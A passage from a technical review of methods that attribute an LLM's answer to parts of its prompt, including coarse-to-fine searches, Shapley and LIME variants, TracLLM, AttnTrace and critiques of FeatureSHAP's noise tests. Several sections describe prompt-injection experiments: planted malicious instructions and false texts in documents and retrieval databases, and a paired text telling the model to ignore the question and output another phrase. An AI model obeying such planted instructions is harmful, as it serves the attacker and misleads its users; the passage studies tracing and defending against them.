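Suppose a 10,000-token document is split into 40 chunks of 250 tokens, each with ten sentences of about 19 words. The search uses leave-one-out and keeps the top two units at each level. It scores the 40 chunks, then the 20 sentences in the top two chunks, then the roughly 38 words in the top two sentences.

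The user also has to decide whether to leave the rejected text in every later prompt or delete it and continue the search with only the selected units.

| Level | Units scored | Tokens read, rejected text stays | Tokens read, rejected text deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full document | – | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chunks | 40 | 390,000 | 390,000 |
| Sentences | 20 | 199,500 | 10,000 |
| Words | 38 | 380,000 | 1,900 |
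| Total | 98 | 979,500 | 411,900 |

The search takes 99 calls and costs $2.26 if it keeps the rejected text. If it deletes that text, it takes 101 calls, because each shortened document needs its own call for comparison, but costs $1.13. Token-level leave-one-out takes 10,001 calls and costs $230. These figures use the Sonnet rates from the cost section and assume 300-token answers.

Deleting the rejected text takes less compute, but each later score then measures a sentence's effect within a 500-token excerpt. The model may respond differently to the excerpt than to the whole document.

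*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses the version that deletes text. It assumes that the drop from removing a whole paragraph is close to the sum of the drops from removing its sentences one at a time. For Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA, the two figures had a correlation of 0.97. This supports the search for typical questions, but the assumption could still fail badly for a few paragraphs.

Liu and colleagues also used small models to score the large model's answers. Leave-one-out scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70B model, and scores from a 1B model had a correlation of 0.88. These scores agreed much more closely than those Rauba and colleagues compared between models, probably because the small models came from the same family as the large one and scored a fixed answer instead of writing their own. A cautious user can have the small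 model choose which units to keep and the large model rescore them. The 8B model's top ten units included 85% of the units that stood out for the 70B model. Liu and colleagues made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster by combining small models, coarse-to-fine search and reuse of stored computation.

### How the search loses evidence

The search never returns to a chunk it rejects at the first level, so the scoring rule matters most there. Leave-one-out and single-text scoring, which gives the model one chunk alone, both take little compute but have opposite weaknesses. In the table, the value is 1 if the model gives the original answer and 0 if it does not.

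| What produces the answer | Leave-one-out | Chunk alone | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two chunks, only together | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Either of two chunks | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Two facts together, each stated in two chunks | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the last row's case, both low-compute rules miss every relevant chunk. Suppose the question is whether Alice is taller than Charlie. Two chunks state that Alice is taller than Bob, and two others state that Bob is taller than Charlie. Removing any one chunk changes nothing, because another chunk repeats the fact, and no chunk alone is enough to answer the question. Both rules therefore give all four chunks a score of zero, and the search continues in chunks that have nothing to do with the answer.

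Shapley values detect all four chunks, but the search can still fail if it keeps only two. The four chunks have equal scores, so the choice between them is arbitrary, and two of the six possible pairs contain the same fact twice. If the search keeps one of those pairs and deletes the other chunks, the model can no longer reach the original answer, and all remaining scores are meaningless.

Repetition inside a single chunk causes a different problem. Removing the chunk removes both copies, so the chunk scores high, but each of its sentences scores zero when removed alone. The user can detect this without further calls by comparing the chunk's score with the sum of its sentences' scores. A large gap means Liu and colleagues' assumption has failed for that chunk. Their method can't correct this, because they designed it to reproduce leave-one-out scores and judged it by how well it did so.

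Using both cheap rules at the first level handles the cases in the first two rows of the table. The 40 single-chunk prompts add only about $0.14 to the bill, because together they contain 10,000 tokens, as many as one copy of the document. The case in the last row requires a method that removes several chunks at once.

### Refining without deleting the rest

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduces MExGen, which extends LIME and SHAP to generated text. MExGen first scores the sentences in the prompt, then splits a few of them into phrases or words. It scores these smaller units together with the remaining sentences, which stay in the prompt whole. A sentence that scored low at first can therefore score higher in the next round, although the method will not split it.

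In the experiments on summaries, Monteiro Paes and colleagues scaled the sentence scores from −1 to 1 and split up to three sentences whose absolute score exceeded a threshold. The threshold was between 0.3 and 0.5, depending on the model and scoring method. For question answering on short paragraphs, they split only the top sentence. To find phrases, they cut each sentence's dependency parse into pieces of at most ten tokens and merged fragments that were too small.

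MExGen offers several value functions, which the paper calls *scalarizers*. One is the average log probability of the original answer's tokens, and others compare the new text with the original answer. One of these uses a model trained to judge whether one text implies another, which should distinguish answers that differ only by a "not" better than embeddings do. Among the scalarizers that don't need log probabilities, BERTScore gave the rankings closest to the log probability rankings for summaries.

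The user can choose between two scoring methods whose cost grows in proportion to the number of units:

- **L-SHAP** estimates something like a Shapley value from each unit's neighbourhood. In the experiments, it considered the two units on either side and removed at most two of them along with the unit itself. With stored responses, this works out to about nine calls per unit.
- **C-LIME** fits a linear surrogate to ten samples per unit. Ordinary LIME may remove nearly the whole text, but C-LIME removes at most three units at a time, so the samples stay close to the original prompt.

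Both methods handle repetition in a long document poorly. When L-SHAP scores a unit, it never removes that unit together with a copy more than two places away, so distant copies both score zero. C-LIME can remove distant copies together but rarely does. With 40 chunks and 400 samples, a given pair would be missing together in fewer than two samples on average, even if every sample removed three chunks. The effect of removing both copies therefore has little influence on the surrogate.

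Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the methods by removing the highest-scoring text, up to 20% of the tokens, and measuring how far the value fell, so higher figures are better.

| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out in MExGen | SHAP's partition explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM summaries, DistilBART | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSUM summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
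| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, DistilBART | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD questions, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

The paper states that C-LIME consistently does best, but L-SHAP beats it in one row and ties with it in another. The leave-one-out column is more useful for someone who must limit model calls, because leave-one-out needs about a tenth of C-LIME's calls and achieves 86% to 98% of its result. Much of MExGen's advantage over the partition explainer with DistilBART therefore seems to come from its use of sentences and phrases, not from the more elaborate scoring. All three models are old and small by current standards, and the texts were news articles and single paragraphs, so the results are weak evidence of how the methods would perform on documents of 10,000 tokens.

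In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 56% preferred explanations that went down to phrases and 44% preferred explanations that stopped at sentences, a difference that could be due to chance. Users can stop at the sentence scores if those already answer their question.

MExGen remains in use. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applied it with L-SHAP to Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, scoring the sentences in a passage and then the words in the highest-scoring sentence.

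### Halving the groups

TracLLM, which Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, designed for long documents, finds the K passages that contributed most to an answer. A typical use is to find an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page. The search works as follows:

1. Halve the document repeatedly until there are more than K groups of passages.
2. Score each group.
3. Keep the K groups with the highest scores and delete the rest.
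4. Halve every group that still contains more than one passage, and return to step 2.
5. Stop when each of the K groups is a single passage.

Each round scores at most 2K groups. If scoring them takes A(K) calls, the search takes on the order of A(K) × log n calls for n passages, because each round halves the size of the groups. With Shapley values from e random orders, that is about K × e × log n calls, compared with n × e for scoring every passage directly.

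For example, with 200 passages, a K of 5 and 20 random orders, the search begins with eight groups of 25 passages and scores at most 58 groups over six rounds. That takes about 1,160 calls, compared with 4,000 for ordinary permutation sampling. With 2,000 passages, the search takes nine rounds and about 1,760 calls, compared with 40,000 for permutation sampling.

A Shapley value averages a group's contributions over all orders, including uninformative ones. To give important groups higher scores, Wang and colleagues' TracLLM averages only the largest 20% of contributions. If five passages each contain the same instruction, each has a Shapley value of only 0.2, but with 20 orders, the average of the largest 20% is about 0.8. However, the scores no longer add up to the total effect, and random noise raises the scores of irrelevant groups too. TracLLM's scores are therefore useful for ranking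 passages but don't measure how much each contributed.

The method also runs the search with leave-one-out and with single-text scoring. It doubles the leave-one-out scores, then gives each passage the highest of its three scores. This *ensemble* needs only one of the three rules to detect a passage, so it can handle every case in the table of lost evidence.

Using Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues compared the method with others by planting malicious text and checking whether each method could find it. In documents of about 11,000 words from the MuSiQue dataset, they inserted the same malicious instruction at five random places and split the text into 100-word passages. In a second test, they placed five false texts in a database, from which the system retrieved 50 texts for each question from the Natural Questions dataset. Each method named five passages. Precision is the share of these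 five that were malicious, and recall is the share of all malicious passages that the method found.

| Method | MuSiQue precision | MuSiQue recall | Seconds | Natural Questions precision | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 | 0.24 | 33 |
| Passage alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 | 0.87 | 2 |
| LIME, 500 samples | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 | 0.83 | 180 |
| Shapley, 5 or 10 orders | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 | 0.82 | 152 |
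| Shapley, 20 orders | 0.95 | 0.78 | 1,876 | 0.89 | 304 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 | 0.89 | 144 |

Even the best methods have recall below 0.8 on MuSiQue because each document had about six malicious passages and a method could select only five. There were about six because an instruction can span two passages.

TracLLM matches the 20-order Shapley estimate in about a fifth of the time on MuSiQue and half the time on the shorter Natural Questions inputs. Its speed advantage grows with input length, and in a single test at 40,000 words it was 18 times faster. Leave-one-out does very badly, as expected when the input contains five copies of the same instruction.

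However, scoring each passage alone is just as accurate on MuSiQue and takes four seconds instead of 404. Each prompt then contains only 100 words, and one copy of the instruction is enough to produce the false answer. TracLLM is worth the extra time in other conditions, such as when only one instruction is planted. Its recall then averaged 0.93 over three datasets, compared with 0.84 for scoring each passage alone.

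The gap is much wider when two texts work only in combination. Wang and colleagues planted one text saying that Bob's favourite phrase is "No idea." and another telling the model to ignore the question and output Bob's favourite phrase. For GPT-4o mini, TracLLM had a recall of 0.95, compared with 0.14 for single-text scoring. This is the best direct evidence that a coarse-to-fine search can keep chunks that matter only in combination. Wang and colleagues report no test in which several texts had to work together and each also had a duplicate.

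Wang and colleagues also prove that the search finds every relevant passage if three conditions hold. The answer must either require all the relevant passages or need only one, whichever one it is; K must be at least the number of relevant passages; and the Shapley values must be exact. Then a group with no relevant passage has a Shapley value of zero and any other group has a positive one, so the search never deletes a relevant passage.

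The proof does not cover the example about Alice's height. Suppose both chunks about Alice and Bob fall into the same group as one of the chunks about Bob and Charlie. That group produces the answer alone, so the remaining chunk adds nothing, regardless of order, and the search may delete it. The passages the search keeps are still enough to explain the answer, but the list is incomplete.

K has to be guessed, since nobody knows beforehand how many passages matter. Wang and colleagues therefore delete the K passages that the search found and run the model again. If the answer stays the same, they repeat the search on the remaining passages. With ten planted instructions and a K of 5, this took 2.11 searches on average and found 80% of the malicious passages. The false answer appeared in 79% of cases before the deletions and 1% afterwards.

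The true cause is known in these experiments, but a planted instruction is an unusually strong cause. An ordinary summary may depend a little on fifty passages, in which case a search for the top five would be misleadingly simple. Wang and colleagues also tested ordinary answers to Natural Questions, and GPT-4o mini judged that the top passage supported the answer in 77% of cases. This tests whether the passage could justify the answer, but doesn't test whether the model used it.

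### Favouring nearly empty prompts

TextGenSHAP is an earlier coarse-to-fine method for long inputs. It computes Shapley values for whole documents, then for the sentences in documents whose values exceed a threshold, and then for the words in sentences whose values exceed another threshold. For T5-XXL, this reduced the time from 20.3 hours to 1.96 hours, as described in the section on cost.

The time saved depends heavily on the thresholds. With both at 10%, the search took 4.76 hours. Raising one of them to 30% reduced this to 2.09 hours, and raising the other as well saved only another eight minutes. The speed test does not show how many important words the higher thresholds discard, so the fastest setting may not be the best.

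Enouen and colleagues also tried a version of the Banzhaf value that keeps each document with a probability of 10% instead of 50%. This gives more credit to duplicate evidence. If five documents state the same fact, each one matters only when the other four are absent, which happens in 6% of coalitions at 50% and 66% at 10%. However, facts that are useful only together get less credit, because a document's partner is present in 10% of coalitions instead of 50%.

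Enouen and colleagues used the scores to reorder the documents that a search engine had retrieved, and measured how early the relevant ones appeared. On Natural Questions, the search engine's own order scored 84.2, and all three kinds of attribution score raised this to between 88.5 and 88.7. On MIRACL, a harder dataset, the search engine scored 80.2. Shapley values lowered this to 77.3 and ordinary Banzhaf values to 78.2, but the 10% version raised it to 82.4. This only weakly suggests that sparse prompts give repeated evidence fairer credit, because people had labelled just ten documents per question in MIRACL, and the advantage nearly disappeared when the researchers added automatic labels.

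### Choosing the next prompt from the results so far

The methods above set all their prompts at the start of each level. CAMAB, the bandit method from the section on cost, chooses each coalition based on the previous results, and a user could apply it at any level of a coarse-to-fine search. Pan and colleagues used sentences as units but note that the method also works with paragraphs or tokens.

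With 40 calls per question on 200 HotpotQA questions, CAMAB's top sentence was one that people had marked as a supporting fact 78% of the time, compared with 68% for KernelSHAP and about 6% for a random choice. CAMAB had no lead on news summaries from CNN/Daily Mail, where removing the top three sentences lowered the value by 0.840 for CAMAB and 0.843 for KernelSHAP. Pan and colleagues suggest that any method can easily find the main points of news articles because they appear in predictable places.

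For a first pass over 40 chunks, CAMAB would need perhaps 40 to 60 calls, about as many as leave-one-out. Because it removes many chunks at once, it can detect evidence that leave-one-out misses. But it may miss a duplicate, because once one copy has a high estimate, the method nearly always keeps that copy in the prompt, and the other then seems to add nothing. Pan and colleagues warn more generally that the method can settle on a good but incomplete set of sentences, especially when the values are noisy. CAMAB also needs log probabilities.

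### Checking what the search kept

Two extra calls can reveal most of the failures in this section, whichever method the user chooses:

- Run the full document without the units that the search kept. If the answer stays the same, other parts of the document also support it, or the model knew the answer already. Running the question with no document distinguishes between the two.
- Run the kept units without the rest of the document. If the answer changes, the search has rejected something the model needed.

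If the model's answers vary from run to run, each check needs several responses. If a check fails, the remedy is to keep more units at the first level or to score that level with Shapley values, because splitting the kept units further can't recover what the search deleted.

### Attention weights and long conversations

Even TracLLM takes minutes per answer. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, avoids running hundreds of altered prompts by using the model's attention weights to look for the important passages. These weights measure how strongly the internal representation of one token draws on another. The method gives an open model the document and the answer, and scores each passage by the attention weights from the answer's tokens to the passage's tokens. It averages only the passage's highest-scoring tokens because the weights on most tokens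 are noise.

Duplicates are a problem for AttnTrace too, because when several passages support the same answer, the attention spreads across them and each one scores lower. AttnTrace therefore repeats the calculation on random subsets of the passages, which contain fewer duplicates, and averages the results. On HotpotQA with planted false texts, AttnTrace had a precision of 0.95 and took about 10 seconds, while TracLLM had a precision of 0.80 and took more than 100 seconds.

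These are strong results for finding planted text, but attention weights do not measure how the answer would change without a passage. To measure that, a user can run a separate test that deletes the passages AttnTrace ranks highest. For closed models such as GPT-5, AttnTrace suggests using the attention weights of an open model such as Llama 3.1 8B, which helps only if both models respond to the same passages.

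In conversations with AI agents, one search may not be enough to find the original cause of an output. *Tokengeist* (2026) points out that TracLLM, AttnTrace and similar methods treat the context as one flat text that led to a single answer. Suppose an agent reads a web page, summarizes it and acts on the summary several turns later. A search through the final prompt may find only the summary, although the cause was a sentence on the web page. The user then has to run a second search, this time through the web page, to explain the summary.

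## Testing the explanations against each other

For the same prompt, TokenSHAP might return 142 small scores and FeatureSHAP seven large ones, so the two lists can't be compared score by score. A fair test converts both lists into the same kind of prediction, such as which quarter of the prompt the answer depends on most, and then runs the model to see which prediction is correct.

### What each test measures

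| Test | Procedure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Remove the highest-scoring text and see how far the value falls | Faithfulness |
| Sufficiency | Keep only the highest-scoring text and see how much of the value remains | Faithfulness |
| Injected irrelevant text | Add text that has no effect and check that it scores low | Faithfulness (false credit only) |
| Planted cause | Add text that changes the answer and check that it scores high | Faithfulness |
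| Repeated runs | Run the method again and compare the scores | Stability |
| Marked words | Compare the scores with the words people mark as important | Plausibility |
| Human ratings | Ask people whether the explanation looks right or helps them | Plausibility and usefulness |

People who rate an explanation see a prompt, an answer and some highlighting. They can't see how the model would have answered a different prompt, so their ratings measure plausibility even when the question is about faithfulness. Agreement with another language model's assessment also measures plausibility.

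No single faithfulness test catches every error. A method can correctly give irrelevant text a low score and still miss the real cause of an answer. Planting a known cause, as in the tests of TracLLM, shows whether a method misses it, but a planted instruction usually has a much stronger effect than ordinary text.

### Removing the same amount of text

Comparing methods by removing each one's top unit is unfair when the units differ in size. In a 100-word prompt, this might remove 25 words for a sentence-level method and only one for a word-level method. The test should remove the same number of words for both. It is easiest to base that number on the method with the larger units, because its units can only be removed whole.

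Repeating the test with different amounts of text removed gives a *deletion curve*. CafGa, the tool by Boyle and colleagues, plots both this curve and an *insertion curve*, which shows how the value changes as text is added back.

An equal word count still leaves a bias. Deleting 25 scattered words can break every sentence in the prompt, while deleting one sentence leaves the others intact. Word-level methods can therefore do well on deletion tests simply because they do more damage. The remedy is to compare each method with random deletions of the same kind. The figures here are invented:

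| Text removed (25 of 100 words) | Value left | Value left after random removal of the same kind | Advantage over random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 25 words | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Top sentence | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

The word-level method produces the larger drop, but random words would have produced one nearly as large. The sentence-level method picks out content that random sentences rarely contain.

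Sufficiency tests have the opposite bias. They favor larger units because a single sentence is a readable prompt, while 25 scattered words usually aren't. Running both tests with random controls reduces the risk that the choice of test determines which explanation scores best.

The following function does this for one prompt. `value` takes a text and returns its value, and `budget` is the number of words to remove or keep.

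```python
import random
from statistics import mean

def take(units, scores, budget):
    chosen, used = set(), 0
    for i in sorted(range(len(units)), key=lambda i: -scores[i]):
        size = len(units[i].split())
        if used + size <= budget:
            chosen.add(i)
            used += size
    return chosen

def advantage(units, scores, value, budget, controls=20, seed=0):
    rng = random.Random(seed)

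    def run(s):
        top = take(units, s, budget)
        rest = " ".join(u for i, u in enumerate(units) if i not in top)
        kept = " ".join(u for i, u in enumerate(units) if i in top)
        return value(rest), value(kept)

    rest, kept = run(scores)
    chance = [run([rng.random() for _ in units]) for _ in range(controls)]
    return (mean(r for r, _ in chance) - rest,
            kept - mean(k for _, k in chance))
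```

The two results measure the explanation's advantage over random selection in the deletion test and the sufficiency test. With 20 controls, the function makes 42 model calls. It skips units that would exceed the budget, so the budget must be large enough for the top unit.

A deletion test that removes only the top unit is circular for leave-one-out, because leave-one-out already scores each unit by the drop when that unit is removed. One of the AgentSHAP tests had this problem. It helps to remove several units together and to measure the drop with a value function that none of the methods used for scoring.

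### Equal calls and repeated runs

Each method should get the same number of model calls, counting any calls used to split the prompt into units. Leave-one-out over 142 tokens takes 143 calls, which is enough to compute exact Shapley values over seven groups. A comparison that gives the grouped method only eight calls is still useful, but it doesn't test the best version of grouping possible with 143.

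To test stability, a user can run each method five times, mark the top quarter of the words each time, and measure how much the marked text overlaps between runs. This works for units of any size, but chance agreement depends on the number of units. Two random rankings put the same unit first one time in seven when there are seven sentences, and one time in 142 when there are 142 tokens. Each method therefore again needs a random control with the same units.

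If a language model splits the prompt into groups, each repeated run should split it again. Vitale and colleagues measured how often FeatureSHAP's splitter returned the same groups, but not how much the scores changed when the groups differed.

### FeatureSHAP's noise tests

To test FeatureSHAP, Vitale and colleagues injected irrelevant text, adapting the experiment that Horovicz and Goldshmidt had used for TokenSHAP:

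1. Split the prompt into units and insert one extra unit of similar length at a random position.
2. Run the model with and without the extra unit, and keep the prompt only if the two outputs match exactly.
3. Score all the units and record the share of the total that goes to the extra one. This share is the *noise score*, and the ideal is zero.

The extra unit was either nonsense or text borrowed from another prompt in the same dataset. The nonsense came from a pool of 20 sentences written by GPT, including one about zebras that navigate caves by sonar. With borrowed text, a prompt about strings might gain an instruction to implement binary search.

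The models were three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and GPT-4.1 nano, all at temperature 0. They wrote code for prompts from BigCodeBench and summarized Python functions from CodeSearchNet, which supplied 846 examples. FeatureSHAP had three competitors:

- **Random scores** between 0 and 1, rescaled to add up to 1.
- **An LLM rater**, GPT-5 mini, which read the prompt, the output and the list of units and assigned scores that add up to 1. It had no examples to follow and took part only in the test with borrowed text.
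- **TokenSHAP**, with token scores that add up to 1, summed over the tokens of each unit.

The December 2025 preprint compares FeatureSHAP only with the random scores and the LLM rater. Vitale and colleagues added TokenSHAP to the comparison in the 2026 journal version. Both versions discuss LIME, but neither compares FeatureSHAP with it.

These are the mean noise scores for nonsense sentences:

| Task | Model | Prompts | FeatureSHAP | TokenSHAP | Random |
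|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Qwen 3B | 245 | 0.011 | 0.044 | 0.168 |
| Writing code | Qwen 7B | 395 | 0.021 | 0.047 | 0.161 |
| Writing code | Qwen 32B | 341 | 0.010 | 0.054 | 0.167 |
| Writing code | GPT-4.1 nano | 127 | 0.029 | 0.102 | 0.180 |
| Summarizing | Qwen 3B | 159 | 0.049 | 0.070 | 0.173 |
| Summarizing | Qwen 7B | 284 | 0.021 | 0.054 | 0.194 |
| Summarizing | Qwen 32B | 203 | 0.017 | 0.041 | 0.194 |
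| Summarizing | GPT-4.1 nano | 217 | 0.034 | 0.097 | 0.181 |

And these are the means for borrowed text:

| Task | Model | Prompts | FeatureSHAP | TokenSHAP | LLM rater | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Qwen 3B | 114 | 0.009 | 0.067 | 0.028 | 0.157 |
| Writing code | Qwen 7B | 210 | 0.018 | 0.096 | 0.022 | 0.170 |
| Writing code | Qwen 32B | 145 | 0.018 | 0.098 | 0.025 | 0.146 |
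| Writing code | GPT-4.1 nano | 54 | 0.025 | 0.107 | 0.014 | 0.163 |
| Summarizing | Qwen 3B | 119 | 0.034 | 0.060 | 0.025 | 0.163 |
| Summarizing | Qwen 7B | 186 | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.026 | 0.180 |
| Summarizing | Qwen 32B | 143 | 0.017 | 0.049 | 0.022 | 0.166 |
| Summarizing | GPT-4.1 nano | 148 | 0.035 | 0.123 | 0.031 | 0.190 |

FeatureSHAP has a lower mean than both TokenSHAP and the random scores in every row, and all the differences are statistically significant. Its median is zero in every row. TokenSHAP's median is also zero in six of the 16 rows and reaches as high as 0.088 in the others, while the random medians range from 0.127 to 0.177.

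Compared with the LLM rater, FeatureSHAP has the lower mean in five rows and the higher mean in three. The paired test found no significant difference in two of those three. In the third, summaries by GPT-4.1 nano, the test favoured FeatureSHAP despite its higher mean, because FeatureSHAP usually gave the noise zero importance but occasionally gave it a lot.

### Zero by construction

FeatureSHAP can hardly fail this test if it runs only the leave-one-out prompts. To score the noise, it deletes the noise and compares the new output with the output for the noisy prompt. But deleting the noise restores the original prompt, and step 2 kept only prompts whose outputs with and without the noise match. The similarity is therefore 1, the highest possible value, so no other unit can score lower than the noise.

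For example, suppose the prompt "Sort list descending" gains a nonsense sentence that passes the filter, and the other leave-one-out values stay as they were:

| Unit | Value without it | Raw score | Score after subtracting the minimum and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sort" | 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| "list" | 0.7 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| "descending" | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Nonsense | 1 | −0.50 | 0 |

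Vitale and colleagues give no formula for the rescaling, and Horovicz and Goldshmidt say only that TokenSHAP normalises its scores. The raw scores at this setting add up to zero, but FeatureSHAP's published scores run from 0 to 1 and add up to 1, so some step must remove the negative values. Subtracting the lowest score from all the scores gives the noise a score of zero, as does replacing negative scores with zero. Taking absolute values could give the noise a high score, but this would be hard to reconcile with medians of zero.

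Exact Shapley values would make the test harder. The filter ensures that the noise has no effect when all the other units are present, but the noise could still change the output in smaller coalitions, which also count toward Shapley values.

Vitale and colleagues report in the preprint that they used a sampling ratio of zero, and they give exact scores as the reason for excluding prompts with more than 12 units. In the journal version, they repeat both statements and add that a ratio of zero means "considering only the essential feature combinations". They also report that, in a separate efficiency test, FeatureSHAP ran an average of about seven coalitions per prompt for writing code and five for summaries.

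The noise tests almost certainly used leave-one-out, which fits the counts of five or seven coalitions. Random scores that add up to 1 average 1/n per unit when there are n units, so random scores of 0.161 to 0.194 for the noise imply about five or six units per prompt, including the noise. Exact values for that many units would take 32 or 64 coalitions.

In that case every FeatureSHAP noise score should be exactly zero, but the means range from 0.009 to 0.049. Small differences between runs at temperature 0 could explain this, or the splitter could have attached the noise to a neighbouring unit. Some prompts might also produce the same output whichever unit is missing. If the software then gives every unit an equal share, the noise gets about a sixth. For Qwen 3B writing code, this would produce the mean of 0.011 if it happened in only about 7% of the prompts.

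TokenSHAP lacks this protection because it deletes the nonsense sentence one token at a time, and the filter never checked whether those partial sentences leave the output unchanged. Suppose the sentence in the example has ten tokens, and deleting either one of two tokens lowers the similarity to 0.9. Those two tokens then account for 0.2 of a total drop of 1.7, so the noise score is 0.12, even though deleting the whole sentence has no effect.

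FeatureSHAP's score of zero is more useful for judging whether the whole sentence mattered. But a single leave-one-out deletion gives the same result, so the tests support scoring a sentence as one unit, not any particular way of combining coalitions. The value functions may also have differed. FeatureSHAP used CodeBLEU or BERTScore, TokenSHAP uses TF-IDF by default, and the baseline's description doesn't specify one.

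Other features of the test also limit what the low scores prove:

- **A method can pass without running the target model.** The LLM rater does about as well as FeatureSHAP by spotting text that doesn't belong. Giving all the credit to the longest unit would also work on most prompts, since the noise is about as long as an average unit.
- **The filter removes most prompts.** Of roughly 990 BigCodeBench prompts with at most 12 units, only 54 survived the test with borrowed text for GPT-4.1 nano. The results therefore describe prompts on which the model is unusually insensitive to added text.
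- **The test says nothing about the high scores.** Vitale and colleagues ran no deletion or sufficiency test, so the claim in their abstract that FeatureSHAP has "higher fidelity than baseline methods" rests on the noise scores.

A harder version would insert two sentences, one with no effect and one that changes the output, such as "Name the function alpha." The researcher would check the effect of each sentence in the full prompt and in several random coalitions. A good method should rank the active sentence well above the inert one, which the longest-unit rule could not do reliably.

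### Run time and monetary cost

The journal version also compares the cost of the two methods on 400 prompts from each dataset, using an H100 graphics processor. The counts exclude the run on the full prompt, and the dollar figures are for GPT-4.1 nano.

| Task and measure | FeatureSHAP | TokenSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code, altered prompts | 7 | 142 |
| Writing code, time with GPT-4.1 nano | 15 s | 51 s |
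| Writing code, time with Qwen 32B | 14 s | 58 s |
| Writing code, cost | $0.002 | $0.015 |
| Summarizing, altered prompts | 5 | over 120 |
| Summarizing, time across the four models | 1.5–3.4 s | 9–28 s |
| Summarizing, cost | under $0.0002 | $0.005 |

For code generation, FeatureSHAP runs a twentieth as many altered prompts, but it takes about a quarter of the time and costs about an eighth as much. Time and cost fall less than the number of prompts partly because of the splitter's model call and the CodeBLEU comparisons. Summaries don't need the splitter's model call, and their cost falls roughly in proportion to the number of prompts.

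TokenSHAP must have used a ratio of zero too, because any meaningful share of the coalitions of 142 tokens would be far too many to evaluate. Both methods therefore removed one unit at a time, and the savings come entirely from having fewer units. Vitale and colleagues also conclude that a low sampling ratio gives competitive quality, but they tested no higher ratio for comparison.

### The survey of 37 people

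Vitale and colleagues also asked 37 people from their academic network to judge six FeatureSHAP explanations, three for writing code and three for summaries. Eighteen were doctoral students, eight were master's students and seven worked in industry. The examples covered short, medium and long inputs, and GPT-4.1 nano produced all the outputs.

Participants saw the input with its units shaded by score, next to the model's output. They rated the shading from 1 to 5 on faithfulness (whether the darkest parts mattered most to the output) and usefulness (whether it helped them understand and check the output). The overall median was 4 for both ratings on both tasks, but the median for faithfulness was 3 on the second code-writing example.

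The survey's faithfulness question measured plausibility, because respondents couldn't run the model on altered prompts. The preprint and the journal version both report ratings of FeatureSHAP alone, so the survey doesn't show whether people would prefer it to token scores, or even to random shading of the same units. By contrast, participants in the study by Boyle and colleagues chose between three kinds of explanation.

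The written comments are more informative than the median. One participant said they would rewrite a prompt after seeing that the model put little weight on the instruction about regular expressions. Another worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well while ignoring the rest. That worry is justified because the shading doesn't show whether the code meets a requirement.

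### LIME against an interpreter trained in advance

In August 2026, Rezaee and colleagues ran the missing comparison with LIME, though for a different method. Their interpreter, ESCI, learns from examples and then scores the sentences of a new prompt without calling the language model at all:

1. Collect 20,000 prompts and answers from the model.
2. Train an *energy model*, which gives a low number, or energy, to prompts and answers that belong together and a high number to mismatched ones.
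3. Train the interpreter to pick prompt sentences that have a low energy with a chosen answer sentence, while the remaining sentences have a high one. A penalty keeps the selection small.
4. From time to time, run the language model on the selected sentences and use its answers to correct the energy model.

Training takes about 30 hours on two T4 graphics processors, and each language model and task needs its own interpreter.

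The study adapts LIME to sentences in two forms. Both draw up to 1,000 altered prompts and fit a lasso, choosing the penalty by cross-validation. Their kernel is slightly narrower than the default, with a width equivalent to about 18 on the scale of LIME's library. The text-only form generates a new answer for each altered prompt and measures its BERTScore similarity to the chosen answer sentence. The probability-based form keeps that sentence fixed and adds up the log probabilities of its tokens.

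To test faithfulness, Rezaee and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B write short biographies from lists of facts. Each method selected the input sentences to which it gave positive scores. *Sufficiency* is how well the new text preserves the chosen answer sentence when the model sees only the selected sentences, and *comprehensiveness* is how well it does so when the model sees the input without them. A faithful method should have high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness, so they subtract comprehensiveness from sufficiency to get a *faithfulness gap*. They measure preservation mainly with a model that judges whether the new text implies the original sentence.

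| Method | Information from the target model | Faithfulness gap, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Log probabilities | 0.149 |
| LIME | Text | 0.131 |
| Leave-one-out | Log probabilities | 0.123 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as rater | Text of the answer | 0.120 |
| ESCI | Text, during training | 0.108 |
| Llama rating its own prompt | Text | 0.066 |
| String matching | Text of the answer | 0.060 |
| Random selection | None | −0.244 |

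LIME scores higher than ESCI and does only slightly worse without log probabilities. On Gemma, text-only LIME also beats ESCI, by 0.250 to 0.228. ESCI beats the models' explanations of themselves only on Llama, contrary to what Rezaee and colleagues write, because Gemma's own ratings reach 0.289. The middle of the Llama ranking is uncertain. The standard deviations for LIME and leave-one-out are about 0.01, and they reflect only variation between repeated runs, not the choice of prompts.

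A larger problem is that the methods did not have to select the same amount of text. If sentences were interchangeable and survival equalled the share of text in the prompt, selecting a share q would give a gap of q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. Selecting 20% of the text at random would score −0.6, 60% would score 0.2, and all of it would score a perfect 1. The random selections in the study are deliberately sparse, which explains at least part of their negative gap. Small differences between the other gaps are hard to interpret without knowing how many sentences each method selected.

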